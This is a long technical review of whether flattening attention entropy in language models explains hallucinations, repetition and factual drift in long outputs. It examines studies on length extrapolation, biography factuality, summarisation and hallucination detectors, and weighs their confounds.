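The best-controlled measurement is in *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026). They measured attention from the last 16 tokens of each of 100 passages, first with about 8,000 tokens of text and then with up to 64,000. The longer versions only added earlier text, so the 16 tokens and the 8,000 before them stayed the same. Any change in attention therefore can't be due to different content in the tokens being measured.

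In a small model with ordinary full attention, mean entropy rose from 4.44 nats at 8,000 tokens to 7.07 at 64,000. This increase of 2.63 nats exceeds the 2.08 nats that an eightfold increase in length adds to the maximum possible entropy. Normalised entropy rose from 0.49 to 0.64, and the effective number of attended tokens corresponding to the mean entropy rose from about 85 to about 1,180. Attention flattened by all these measures, so the result is not an artefact of the rising maximum.

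Hu and colleagues then multiplied the queries by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the position, reaching about 1.2 at 64,000 tokens. This halved the change in entropy and, without retraining, restored much of the model's ability to find facts planted in the text. At 64,000 tokens, accuracy on the simplest version of the task rose from 1% to 100%. Since only the sharpness of attention changed, this is fairly good evidence that flattening was causing the failures.

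They also compared designs that attend to selected blocks of text. The table gives results for models that encode position the same way. The change in entropy is an average of absolute changes, so it does not show whether entropy rose or fell.

| Attention design | Change in entropy from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens (nats) | Planted fact found at 8,000 tokens | At 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 1.66 | 100% | 75% |
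| Full attention with logarithmic scaling | 0.85 | 100% | 100% |
| DashAttention (variable number of blocks) | 1.03 | 85% | 13% |
| Native Sparse Attention (fixed number of blocks) | 0.22 | 89% | 25% |
| HiLS (fixed number of blocks) | 0.15 | 100% | 100% |

Retrieval failed in Native Sparse Attention even though entropy barely changed, because the model chose the wrong blocks. The block containing the planted fact ranked first in at least one layer for 29% of prompts at 8,000 tokens, but for only 6% at 32,000. Monitoring attention entropy would not have detected this failure. A fixed number of blocks does not guarantee stable entropy either, because HiLS models with other position encodings had entropy changes four to nine times as large at 64,000 tokens.

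All of these models had only 345 million parameters and were trained on texts of about 8,000 tokens, so every longer test was outside their training range. A commercial model writing a two-page answer is well within its range. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) reports that models trained on longer sequences had lower attention entropy at every length tested, so models apparently learn during training to counteract some of the dispersion.

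*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) provides the most direct measurement of attention entropy as a model writes its own text. It covers five open-weight models solving puzzles that require exact bookkeeping, such as reordering a list by a series of swaps. Average entropy was around 4 bits (2.8 nats), and it rose by 0.023 to 0.031 bits with each step of reasoning.

They acknowledge that some of this growth is "partly definitional", because the maximum rises as the text gets longer, but argue that entropy rises faster than this effect would explain after position 50. That comparison seems to treat a step as one token, but in these puzzles a step is a whole line containing an operation and the resulting list. Suppose that the prompt has 200 tokens and the model writes 30 steps of 40 tokens each. The maximum entropy then rises by 2.8 bits, while the measured entropy, at 0.023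 bits per step, rises by only 0.7. With an average of 4.2 bits, normalised entropy would fall from about 0.51 to 0.44. These token counts are invented, though the resulting length is close to the average of 1,423 tokens that Guo and colleagues report for Llama 3.3 70B. On these numbers, the models would have attended to more tokens as they wrote, but to a smaller fraction of the tokens available.

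Guo and colleagues also found that higher entropy went with lower accuracy, with correlations between −0.68 and −0.74. They point out that both measures change with the number of steps. The length confound therefore applies to this result.

Other findings suggest that the average hides a lot of variation:

- **Heads.** *From Rigid to Dynamic* (2026) plotted entropy against position for individual heads. Some stayed below a tiny value, such as 0.00001, throughout, while others moved up and down with the content. With 1,000 tokens available, an entropy that low requires one token to lead the rest by about 21 points, so these heads are in no danger of dispersing.
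- **Sinks.** Attention sinks hold entropy down. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Entropy is a Key Factor*, studied what happens when a model processes pieces of a context separately and then combines them. Attention entropy was unusually high and performance suffered, and adding attention sinks reduced both problems.
- **Layers.** The rise in entropy that Veličković and colleagues plotted for Gemma 2B, as they gave it longer lists of numbers, was in the first block, where sinks tend to be weak. Higher layers may not behave the same way.
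- **Windows.** In a layer that attends only to the last 512 tokens, entropy can never exceed 6.24 nats. If a researcher divides by the logarithm of the full text length anyway, a perfectly flat layer of this kind appears to become more concentrated, from 0.69 at 8,192 tokens to 0.56 at 65,536.

The increase in maximum entropy also depends on the length of the prompt. A 400-token answer to a 100-token question makes the available text five times as long and raises the maximum entropy by 1.6 nats. The same answer to an 8,000-token document raises it by 0.05 nats. Softmax dispersion therefore predicts almost no flattening while a model summarizes a long document, which is where faithfulness errors are of most concern.

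Premise 1 is well supported for raw entropy. *Sparse Growing Transformer* (2026) treats it as established, citing earlier work in which entropy rose smoothly along the sequence. Whether attention also becomes flatter relative to the available text depends on the model. It clearly did in a small full-attention model run beyond its training length. There is little evidence for models writing answers of ordinary length, and the figures from Guo and colleagues may show the opposite trend.

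### Repetitive loops

Long outputs sometimes break down into repetition, and two recent papers attribute this to attention collapse. In *On Stable Long-Form Generation*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked models for very long documents and found that the models often stopped early, skipped sections or repeated themselves. To find out why, the researchers measured the attention, averaged over all heads and layers, from each new token to the prompt words stating the requirements.

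He and colleagues show these traces for two models writing a diary with 40 sections. Attention to the requirements spiked whenever a model began a new section. In Qwen2.5-3B the spikes stopped after about 1,500 tokens, attention to the requirements fell to nearly zero, and the model produced repetitive text. They call this attention collapse. Qwen2.5-7B had an unusually large spike at around token 750, just before it jumped from an early section to the last one.

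The paper measured attention but not attention entropy, and we cannot tell from the trace whether entropy rose or fell. If the 3B model had spread its attention evenly over 1,500 tokens, each would have received a weight of 0.0007, and entropy would have been 7.3 nats. If it had fixed on the phrase it was repeating, the requirements would also have received almost no attention, but entropy would have been very low. The direction of cause is also uncertain. A model stuck in a loop never starts a new section, so the spikes would disappear even if something else had caused the loop. He et al. describe the traces as correlational.

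Their remedy raises the probability of the next section's title when a section is long enough, and it stops the model from ending early. This made output lengths much more consistent, but because the method acts on the choice of the next token and not on attention, its success does not show whether attention was at fault.

Fan, Ma and Li (2026), in *Bayesian Repetition Penalty*, define attention collapse as a model getting trapped in repetitive loops. They attribute it to positive feedback, in which attention makes a token more relevant once it has appeared, and therefore more likely to appear again. To create the problem, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on Wikipedia text until its answers became nearly fixed templates. They then continued training while adjusting the probabilities of overused words. The share of repeated word pairs was 0.073 without the adjustment and zero with its strongest version.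 They measured features of the text, such as repeated phrases and the similarity between successive outputs, but did not measure attention. If they are right about the mechanism, attention would tend to concentrate on the repeated token, so attention entropy should fall during these loops.

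## Whether errors become more frequent as an answer goes on

Premise 2 of the attention-collapse hypothesis is that errors become more frequent as the text grows. Researchers can test this without measuring attention by checking each claim in a long answer and noting where the false ones occur. *Know When To Stop*, an early study of this kind, had Llama 2 70B write 500 short biographies, used an automated pipeline to split them into individual facts (about 44 per biography), and checked each fact against Wikipedia.

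They then split each biography's list of facts at every possible point. For each split, they averaged the share of correct facts before it and the share of incorrect facts after it. The highest average was the biography's drift score. A biography scores 1 if all its correct facts come before its incorrect ones. The mean score was 0.78, and six other models, including GPT-4, scored between 0.77 and 0.79.

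The score exaggerates drift, however, because it uses the most favourable cut. If a biography's first fact is correct and 45% of the rest are correct (the overall rate), in no particular order, cutting after the first fact gives (1 + 0.55)/2, or about 0.78. First facts are often easy to get right, since the pipeline counts statements such as "She was born". A shuffling test gives better evidence that a large minority of the biographies did drift. About 40% of them scored 0.75 or more, and when the researchers put the facts of these biographies in random order, fewer than 2% of the shuffles scored as high.

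Drift also tended to start early. In 37% of the biographies, the best cut fell within the first tenth of the facts, and only 34 biographies had ten correct facts before the first error. This pattern suggests that the model has learned only a few facts about a person and fabricates the rest, rather than gradually becoming less accurate.

If a model writes its correct facts first, stopping early should improve accuracy. Ending each generated biography at the best stopping point raised the share of correct facts from 44.6% to 81.7%, but discarded 58% of the correct facts, and finding that point requires knowing which facts are true. A more practical method compared each sentence with three newly generated biographies of the same person and stopped when agreement fell too low. At its strictest setting, it reached 70.2% accuracy and kept 35% of the correct facts. Stopping as soon as the end-of-text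 token was among the ten most probable next tokens gave about the same accuracy but kept only 19% of the correct facts. Output entropy had little correlation with accuracy, so it would have been a poor signal for when to stop.

### Longer answers from GPT-4o

In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people and descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as Hendra virus, changing only the requested length. Their checker compared each fact with a Wikipedia page and then, if necessary, with Google results. Its verdicts matched those of human judges on 89% of facts.

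Accuracy in the biographies fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. In the other descriptions it fell from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500. The drops are small, but they mean the share of false facts in the biographies rose from 5.5% to 9.5%.

Most of the decline seems to come near the start. If a long biography begins with material as accurate as a 100-word one, its second hundred words must be about 90% accurate and the next three hundred about 89%. Sentence-level accuracy in the same study also dropped early, from 97.1% in the first sentence to 92.0% in the second, and was 90.8% across all sentences after the first. The early drop is compatible with a role for attention, because the maximum attention entropy, ln n, also grows fastest while the text is short.

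Zhao and colleagues tested whether early errors cause later ones, whether a longer context makes the model less accurate, and whether the model runs out of facts it has learned well.

To see whether errors spread, they marked each fact as true or false and measured the correlation between facts. It was only about 0.1 for neighbouring facts and close to zero for facts further apart. They also falsified the first sentence of each biography and let GPT-4o continue. For example, they moved Harrison Ford's birth from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943. The false details cut the first sentence's accuracy by 14.13 percentage points, but the second sentence's by only 0.5, and accuracy over all later sentences rose slightly, from 90.8% to 91.2%. The test is less decisive than it looks, because little in an actor's career depends on his exact birth date, and a false profession might have done more damage.

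The test of context length is the most relevant to attention. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o write a section of about 100 to 500 words on a person's early life or personal life, followed by a 200-word section on the person's career, and scored only the career section. With an early-life section first, accuracy was 92.50% after the shortest context and 92.26% after a context of around 400 words. With a personal-life section first, it went from 92.49% to 92.79%. The number of tokens GPT-4o could attend to at the start of the career section roughly tripled, which raises the maximum attention entropy by about 1.1 nats. Either GPT-4o's attention did not flatten much, or the flattening did not hurt accuracy. The contexts were short, though, so the result is weak evidence about outputs of several thousand words.

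Of the proposed causes, the evidence supported only running out of facts. Zhao and colleagues compared 400 words on one part of a person's life with 400 words split evenly between two parts, and pooled the answers so that both conditions covered the same parts equally. Splitting the answer raised accuracy by 2.25 to 2.86 percentage points, for example from 86.0% to 88.3% for early life and career. Total length was the same, so the difference came from how much the model had to write about each part. The same may be true of image descriptions, since *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* found that errors came earlier when researchers cropped the image or described part of it in the prompt.

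The evidence for this explanation is still indirect, because nobody can inspect which facts GPT-4o knows well. Zhao and colleagues also tested no other model. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) reports a result that fits the explanation poorly. When a prompt asked for several specific facts at once, accuracy fell steadily from the first fact requested to the last. The model could not choose which facts to include, so unless the later questions were harder, the decline cannot simply be the result of the model stating the facts it knew best first.

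### Whether one error leads to another

Other studies find a stronger link between early and late errors than Zhao and colleagues did. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* describes "momentum", a tendency for errors to follow errors and correct facts to follow correct facts. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) found that the accuracy of an answer so far strongly predicts the accuracy of what comes next. Among answers with equally accurate beginnings, longer ones still did worse, but this effect was limited and appeared early. The researchers estimated it by statistical adjustment and did not vary length directly.

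Links between early and late errors need not be causal. A model that has little information about a person will get both early and late facts wrong, even if the early errors don't affect the later ones.

In *From Architecture to Output*, Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026) ran an experiment that can separate these possibilities. They took 111 answers in which a model had stated a wrong fact and built on it, replaced the wrong fact with the correct one, and let the model continue. The share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. But replacing the original wrong fact with a different wrong one worked about as well. Among the 97 answers where the model did not refuse to continue, 45% had a later error after the correct fact and 39% after the new wrong one, a difference that chance could easily explain.

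The models did not have the correct answer available either, since they gave it in only 2 of the 111 cases when asked the same question again on its own. The fall to 48.1% probably also overstates how much errors spread, because Sadi and colleagues selected answers that already had claims built on the error, and almost any new continuation would look better by comparison. Their results are compatible with those of Zhao and colleagues if a wrong fact leads to further errors mainly when the next claims elaborate on it, and has little effect on the rest of the answer.

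### The ends of long summaries

When a model summarises a document, the document supplies the facts, so the model cannot run out of them in the same way. Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, asked four models to summarise documents of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. The long summaries ranged from about 200 words for the shortest documents to 2,000 for the longest. The researchers divided each summary into fifths and used a language-inference model to score, from 0 to 1, how well the document supported each fact. Two of the models gave contrasting results on 8,000-token Wikipedia documents.

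| Model | First fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.81 |

At every document length, the last fifth of Llama's summaries scored 3.3 to 11.8 points below the average of the other four fifths. Mistral's last fifth ranged from 5.5 points below that average to 2.3 points above it, with no consistent pattern. Scores for the other two models, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o mini, mostly fell towards the end, as Llama's did. Scores for human-written summaries of news articles dipped in the middle and recovered, so not all summaries get worse at the end.

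These results are better evidence than the biographies that models lose track of the context. But they are not good evidence for flattening, because a summary adds few tokens compared with the document. If flattening caused the decline, document length should matter far more than those added tokens, but in short summaries the decline towards the end was similar for 1,000-token and 8,000-token documents.

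Yang and colleagues also looked at attention weights. Llama's attention to the last sentence of its summary was nearly four times its attention to the first or middle sentence, whereas Mistral's was similar for all three. Yang and colleagues suggest that models hallucinate more as they attend more to their own output. The claim concerns where attention goes, which entropy does not measure, and a contrast between two models is weak support for it.

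With 7,000-token documents, they cut Llama's gap from 10.3 points to 2.0 by summarising each document in pieces and merging the results. This method gives the model less text to process at once, which suggests that the model had trouble using the whole document. A sparse attention method, which restricts attention to fewer tokens, reduced the gap only to 7.0.

Fiction gives less support to premise 2. *Lost in Stories* (2026) counted contradictions in long stories and found that the number grew roughly in proportion to length, so longer stories had more errors but a fairly constant number per page. The constant rate is somewhat surprising, because each new statement has more earlier statements to contradict.

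### Errors that begin at one token

A different view is that the model commits to an error at a single token, often very early, and that the answer's length matters little. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (Akarlar, 2026) sampled 20 completions from Qwen2.5-1.5B for each of 61 prompts. For 27 prompts, the model gave at least two correct and two hallucinated completions. Asked to complete a sentence about the capital of Myanmar, for example, it sometimes wrote "Naypyidaw" and sometimes "Yangon".

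Akarlar compared the model's next-token probabilities in the correct and hallucinated runs. They were identical before the first token and usually very different right after it. Much of this follows from the design. The runs start from the same prompt, so the first probabilities must match. Once the runs contain different words, the probabilities will differ even if both runs are correct.

The paper's second experiment used activation patching, which copies the model's internal activations at a single layer and token from one run into another. Copying from a hallucinated run made a correct run go wrong in up to 87.5% of trials, depending on the layer. Copying in the other direction corrected a hallucinated run in at most 33.3% of trials. Akarlar concludes that a model can easily start hallucinating but has difficulty recovering.

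The comparison lacks a suitable baseline for corruption, however. When Akarlar sampled the prompts again without patching, 10.4% of completions were correct. This is a fair baseline for correction, but the baseline for corruption should be the share of completions that would have been hallucinated without patching. In the paper's full results, that share was 55% across the 27 prompts, and it was probably higher for the eight used in patching, where correct answers were so rare. Corruption averaged 68.5% across layers, so patching may have added little at most of them. Each figure also comes from only 24 trials.

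*Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) studied the token at which a model states its answer, using Qwen and Llama models with up to 72 billion parameters on short factual questions. In 16% to 47% of the wrong answers from instruction-tuned models, the model had given a probability of at least 0.2 to tokens that could begin the correct answer. This share rose with model size. In one case, the correct answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral. "Saint", "St" and "C" had a combined probability of 0.50, but the model chose "Mos", which was the most probable single token at 0.31.

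The model may well have encoded the correct answer in this case, but most of the others are less clear. In about 80% of them, the model started with a correct first token and then went wrong, as when it wrote "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". A high probability for "Adam" does not show that the model had encoded Smith as the answer. The clearer cases, like the cathedral, made up 3% to 10% of all wrong answers.

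Yeom and colleagues also collected 500 one-sentence answers. The probability of the correct answer distinguished right responses from wrong ones at the token where the model stated its answer, but did no better than chance two or more tokens earlier or a few tokens later. This is partly unavoidable because a correct name has almost no probability except where a name belongs.

Human labels avoid that problem. Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, used answers in which annotators had marked the exact words that the source text did not support. Output entropy distinguished the first token of a hallucinated passage from other text with an AUROC close to 0.8. For later tokens in the same passage, the AUROC was barely above 0.5, so the model apparently continues a false passage with about the same entropy as true text. Some of the difference between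 first and later tokens may arise because the start of any new detail, true or false, is hard to predict.

### What each explanation predicts for attention

Running out of known facts and losing track of the context can both make later claims less accurate, but only losing track of the context directly concerns attention. Another experiment by Sadi and colleagues illustrates the difference. They compared Pythia, a family of transformers, with Mamba, a design that replaces attention with a running internal state. Both families had trained on the same text. At 2.8 billion parameters, each model answered just 3 of 200 obscure factual questions correctly. Mamba has no attention weights at all, so errors of recall evidently do not require flattened attention. (With so few correct answers, the comparison could still have missed a modest effect of attention.)

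The two designs did differ in how they used supplied text. When a passage contained a false statement, Pythia repeated it in 650 of 666 tests and Mamba in 566. Attention matters for errors of this kind, but a transformer that copies a false statement has presumably attended to it, so its attention entropy might well be low.

A model can run out of facts about a subject without any change in its attention. Errors should become less frequent when the answer moves to a new subject, as they did in the two-part biographies, but raw attention entropy would tend to keep rising with length. A detector based on entropy would then raise more alarms late in the answer, however well the model knew the new subject.

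If a model gradually relies less on a document as it writes, the change in attention should build up over many tokens before unsupported claims appear. Averaging entropy over a sentence or paragraph could detect this change, provided attention spreads more evenly rather than moving to the model's own recent text.

When an error begins at a single token, any change in attention should appear at or just before the first false word. Later tokens that elaborate on a false name may attend sharply to that name, so entropy could even fall during the rest of the passage. Distinguishing these patterns requires measuring attention entropy at every token and labeling where each false claim begins.

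## Attention entropy of correct and incorrect answers

Most direct tests of attention entropy label whole answers right or wrong, reduce each answer's attention weights to a few numbers, and check whether those numbers differ between the two groups. This can test premise 3, that flatter attention is associated with false content at a comparable point in the text. But the right and wrong answers often differ in other ways, which makes the test unfair.

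### Confidence scores in machine translation

The idea comes from machine translation. As a translation model writes each word, it attends to the words of the source sentence, so its attention weights show roughly which source words it is translating. Rikters and Fishel (2017), in *Confidence through Attention*, noticed that attention was scattered when a translation had little to do with its source. They therefore scored translations partly by an "absentmindedness penalty", the attention entropy averaged over the words of the translation.

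Latvian speakers then compared the output of two translation systems on 200 sentences in each direction. The translation they preferred had the lower entropy in about 56% of pairs for English to Latvian, but only 40% for Latvian to English. The rank correlations between low entropy and preference were 0.123 and −0.200, respectively. One good translation scored badly because it did not follow the source word for word, so some of its words had no clear counterpart. The two systems may also have differed in how sharply they focused attention overall, regardless of the quality of each translation.

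Concentrated attention did not guarantee a good translation either. *Debugging Neural Machine Translations* (2018) describes output that was far too similar to the source sentence, as if the model had copied it instead of translating. Each word attended to a single source word, and one such sentence got a confidence score of 95%. The researchers added a separate penalty for similarity to the source, which cut that score to 25%.

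In *Unsupervised Quality Estimation for Neural Machine Translation*, Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues (2020) ran a larger test on transformers, using 1,000 sentences for each of six language pairs. Professional translators rated the translations from 0 to 100. The table gives correlations with the ratings. A positive number means higher entropy went with worse translations.

| Language pair | Attention entropy, mean of all heads | Attention entropy, best head | Output entropy |
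|---|---|---|---|
| Romanian–English | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Estonian–English | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Nepali–English | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Sinhala–English | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.46 |
| English–Chinese | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| English–German | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.15 |

All the correlations have the sign that premise 3 predicts, but the average over heads correlated less strongly with the human ratings than output entropy did for every language pair. The best single head did about as well as output entropy for Romanian and Estonian, and better for German. However, Fomicheva and colleagues picked that head by its correlation with the human ratings, so its results are optimistic. They suggest that attention entropy predicts translation quality poorly because words in different languages do not map directly onto each other, so a good translation may need to draw on several source words at once.

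These results apply only partly to premise 3. In translation, the source sentence has a fixed length, so attention over it cannot flatten merely because the output is growing. A language model answering a question also attends to its own answer, so its attention can flatten as the answer gets longer.

### Answers supplied by a benchmark

In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, Aizierjiang Aiersilan tested attention entropy on three current language models. Each model read a question followed by a true or false answer that came from a benchmark rather than being written by the model. Aiersilan measured attention entropy at the answer's last token in the first, middle and last layers, averaged it over heads, and counted high entropy as a sign of a false answer.

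Aiersilan used 400 items from each of four datasets. HaluEval-QA, from *HaluEval* (2023), includes a passage of evidence, a correct answer and a false answer written by ChatGPT for each question. TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, and FEVER consists of claims to check against Wikipedia. Aiersilan made the fourth, a synthetic set of simple statements that differ in one fact, such as "Paris" or "Berlin" as the capital of France. The table compares the AUROC of attention entropy with that of hidden-state probes, which are small classifiers trained to detect truth or falsehood from a model's internal activations.

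| Dataset | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Linear probes (range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval-QA | 0.941 | 0.902 | 0.866 | 0.997–0.998 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.603 | 0.581 | 0.489 | 0.904–0.915 |
| FEVER | 0.686 | 0.580 | 0.609 | 0.921–0.960 |
| Synthetic | 0.639 | 0.774 | 0.683 | 0.998–1.000 |

Each attention figure is the best of the three layers, which inflates the results slightly. With 400 items, an uninformative measure would have a best-of-three AUROC of about 0.52 on average, so selection cannot explain the large values, but it does make a value like 0.58 less impressive. Reporting only the best layer also hides reversals, because a layer in which true answers had flatter attention would score below 0.5 and be omitted whenever another layer scored higher. For Qwen2.5 on TruthfulQA, the best layer scored 0.489, so none of the three layers showed flatter attention in false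 answers.

The very high values on HaluEval-QA all came from the first layer, and Aiersilan attributes them to the evidence passage. But Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, found that HaluEval's false answers are also much longer than its correct ones, averaging 11.2 words compared with 2.3. They trained a simple classifier on six surface features of the answer, such as word count and number of negations. Without access to the question or the passage, it achieved an AUROC of 0.973, higher than attention entropy achieved with any of the three models. When they removed the length-related features, the AUROC fell to 0.544.

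The difference in length comes from how *HaluEval* generated its false answers. Its prompt allowed ChatGPT to make a false answer about five words longer than the correct one, but the average gap was nearly nine words.

The extra words raise the maximum entropy, ln n, but this probably matters little. Adding nine words to a 100-word passage and question raises the maximum by less than 0.1 nats. By comparison, the evidence passages in *HaluEvalAudio 1000*, an audio version of part of the dataset, range from 101 to 994 characters, so the maximum can differ by well over 1 nat between questions.

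The last token is a more likely confound. Correct answers in the dataset are often bare phrases with no full stop, such as "Delhi" or "Arthur's Magazine". An 11-word false answer is more likely to be a full sentence and may well end in a full stop. In the first layer, attention has not yet mixed information between tokens, so a head's query depends only on the current token and its position. Every final full stop would therefore produce nearly the same query, whatever the sentence claimed, and the first layer could separate true from false answers by their punctuation. This is a conjecture, because nobody seems to have compared the final punctuation of the two groups, and Aiersilan did not control for final punctuation or length.

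Attention entropy could also reflect a real link between the answer and the evidence. The last word of a correct answer often appears in the passage, and a first-layer head could attend to that earlier copy. This would be a shallow check, since a false answer that used the wrong name from the same passage would also match. Rewriting the correct answers as full sentences ("The head office is in Delhi.") and measuring how far the AUROC drops could help distinguish these explanations.

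Surface features are less of a problem in the other datasets, but attention entropy also does much worse on them. On TruthfulQA, attention entropy reached at most 0.603, while the six-feature classifier of Namjoo and colleagues reached 0.715, mostly by counting negations. On FEVER, the classifier reached only 0.578, so surface features are less likely to explain the 0.686 that attention entropy reached with Llama.

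The synthetic set offers the cleanest comparison because its true and false statements share a prompt and differ in a single fact. Attention was flatter after the false statement in all three models, with AUROCs from 0.64 to 0.77. This modestly supports premise 3, but the set's 400 items come from only 78 facts about capitals, chemical elements, books and planets, so the effective sample is much smaller than 400.

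The hidden-state probes clearly did better, but the comparison favours them. They were trained on labelled answers from the same dataset, whereas attention entropy is a single number that requires no training. In the synthetic set, the same fact could appear in both the training and test data. Probes can also learn surface features. Namjoo and colleagues trained classifiers on the internal representations of nine models using TruthfulQA, then tested them on 131 new pairs in which the false answers had the negations and hedges typical of TruthfulQA's true ones. The classifier for Llama 3.2 3B chose the true answer in only 27% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Training on a cleaned version of TruthfulQA raised this to 45%. The high scores of some probes may partly reflect the way people write benchmark answers.

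Premise 3 is about what happens when a model writes something false, so testing it with supplied answers creates a further difficulty. In "The capital of France is Berlin", the last word is one the model would almost never have chosen, and flatter attention at that point could be a response to an unexpected word. When a model hallucinates, it has usually given the false word a fairly high probability, so the same response might not occur.

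The design also makes some detectors look useless. Methods that sample several answers and check whether they agree scored at most 0.541 in Aiersilan's tests, because they sampled from the question alone, without using the answer being evaluated.

### Length as a hallucination detector

Length also differs between the right and wrong answers that models write themselves. In *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B answered questions from three datasets, including NQ-Open, a set of real Google queries. The prompt asked for brief answers and gave five examples. GPT-4o mini judged the answers. Wrong answers tended to be longer than right ones and to vary more in length.

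Counting the tokens in an answer gave an average AUROC of 0.67 for Llama and 0.69 for Mistral. Averaging the length of ten sampled answers raised this to 0.72 and 0.71. Semantic entropy, which also used ten samples, scored 0.77 and 0.73. The researchers also plotted answer lengths in HaluEval, where hallucinated answers again tended to be longer.

They suggest that a model making something up adds context to keep its answer coherent, and that one error leads to others. Refusals are another part of the explanation, because the study counted them as hallucinations and "I don't have enough information to answer this question" is much longer than "Paris". On NQ-Open, refusals made up about 27% of Llama's answers that counted as wrong, but only about 5% of Mistral's. Length worked nearly as well for Mistral, so refusals cannot be the whole explanation.

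Some sophisticated detectors may owe much of their success to answer length. EigenScore, which measures how much a model's internal states vary across several sampled answers, correlated with length at 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. The study did not test attention entropy, but the same concern applies. If attention entropy rose steadily with length and contained no other information, it would rank answers exactly as length does and have an AUROC of nearly 0.7 in these experiments. An AUROC of 0.7 on answers like these is therefore no evidence that the attention weights reveal anything about truth.

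The labelling method can make length look even more informative. Many studies have used ROUGE-L, which measures how much of an answer's wording matches a reference answer, and counted answers scoring below 0.3 as hallucinations. *The Illusion of Progress* gives the example of a question about when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, with the reference answer "1813". A model replied, correctly, "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." Only one of the twelve words matches, so the answer scores 0.15 and is counted as a hallucination. When the reference is a single word, any correct answer of six or more words scores below 0.3.

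This rule comes close to defining errors by length. When Mistral answered NQ-Open questions without examples to imitate, ROUGE-L marked 7.8% of its answers correct, whereas GPT-4o mini accepted 39.0%. Length had an AUROC of 0.934 with the ROUGE-L labels and 0.634 with those from GPT-4o mini. The same change of labels lowered the AUROC of perplexity, a measure based on the probabilities of the tokens in the answer, from 0.852 to 0.584. In another test, repeating the sentences in Mistral's answers up to four times, which added no new claims, raised the AUROC on NQ-Open from 0.852 to 0.964.

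The main studies of attention entropy in right and wrong answers did not use ROUGE labels, so they avoid this flaw. However, wrong answers are often longer, which could still skew their results.

### Opposite changes in different models

Jalilifard and colleagues tested attention entropy on generated answers to questions from TruthfulQA and NQ-Open. They used GPT-4 to label the answers and checked a sample of 100 prompts by hand. GPT-4's labels were right for 87% to 92% of the answers in that sample, depending on the model.

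In Llama 3.1 8B, and less strongly in Mistral 7B, attention was flatter in hallucinated answers than in correct ones, as premise 3 predicts. In Phi-4 and Qwen3-32B, average entropy was nearly the same for both, but tokens in hallucinated answers attended more to themselves in most heads, especially in the later layers. In Llama and Mistral, tokens in hallucinated answers tended to attend less to themselves.

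The researchers did not compare answers of equal length, and the way they define entropy makes this a serious omission. They treat all the weights in a head as one distribution over pairs of tokens and compute its joint entropy, which has two parts:

joint entropy = H(U) + H(V | U)

Here U is the attending token and V is the token it attends to. The first part, H(U), measures how evenly the total weight is spread across the attending tokens. Each token's attention weights sum to about 1, so H(U) is close to ln N for a text of N tokens. The second part is essentially the average attention entropy of the tokens. Doubling the length of the text therefore adds about 0.69 nats to the total even if the average attention entropy stays the same.

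*The Illusion of Progress* found that wrong answers were longer in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, the same two models in which Jalilifard and colleagues found flatter attention. Both studies included the NQ-Open dataset. Length could therefore account for some or all of the flattening. It would not explain why Phi-4 and Qwen3-32B behaved differently, unless their right and wrong answers were closer in length.

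Jalilifard and colleagues describe the results for all four models as "impaired context sharing", meaning that tokens fail to pass on information properly. The phrase can describe both kinds of change, because a token that attends mostly to itself takes in little from the rest of the text, and one that attends evenly to everything may dilute the few words that matter. They conclude that a correct answer needs a balance between a token's own information and its context.

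This explanation would fit almost any result. The researchers define "outgoingness" as the weight that a pair of tokens gives to other tokens, and say that high values indicate broader sharing of context. Yet hallucinated answers from Llama and Mistral had higher outgoingness, and the researchers interpret this as a sign of impairment. Because they don't say how much sharing is healthy, the theory does not predict whether hallucinations in a new model will come with flatter attention, more self-attention or neither. A better test would be to look for both kinds of failure within one model, for example flat attention in some types of error and excessive self-attention in others.

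A second measure in the paper, Forman–Ricci curvature, raises a similar difficulty. It comes from the mathematics of networks, and a low value indicates a bottleneck, where information depends heavily on one link between two tokens. The curvature formula subtracts a penalty, which the researchers show is smallest when attention is uniform, so flatter attention should mean fewer bottlenecks. But hallucinated answers from Llama had both flatter attention and lower curvature. Longer answers could produce this combination, because entropy grows with the length of the text, and so does the penalty, which adds a term for every neighbouring token.

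To see what entropy contributes to detection, the researchers trained a linear classifier on outgoingness and then added the entropy of each head. This raised the AUROC in all 16 combinations of model, dataset and sampling temperature, by 0.4 to 1.7 percentage points and by 1.1 on average. The full set of features reached an AUROC of 73.5% to 85.3%. In a separate comparison, it usually outperformed a method based on the spectrum of the attention matrix.

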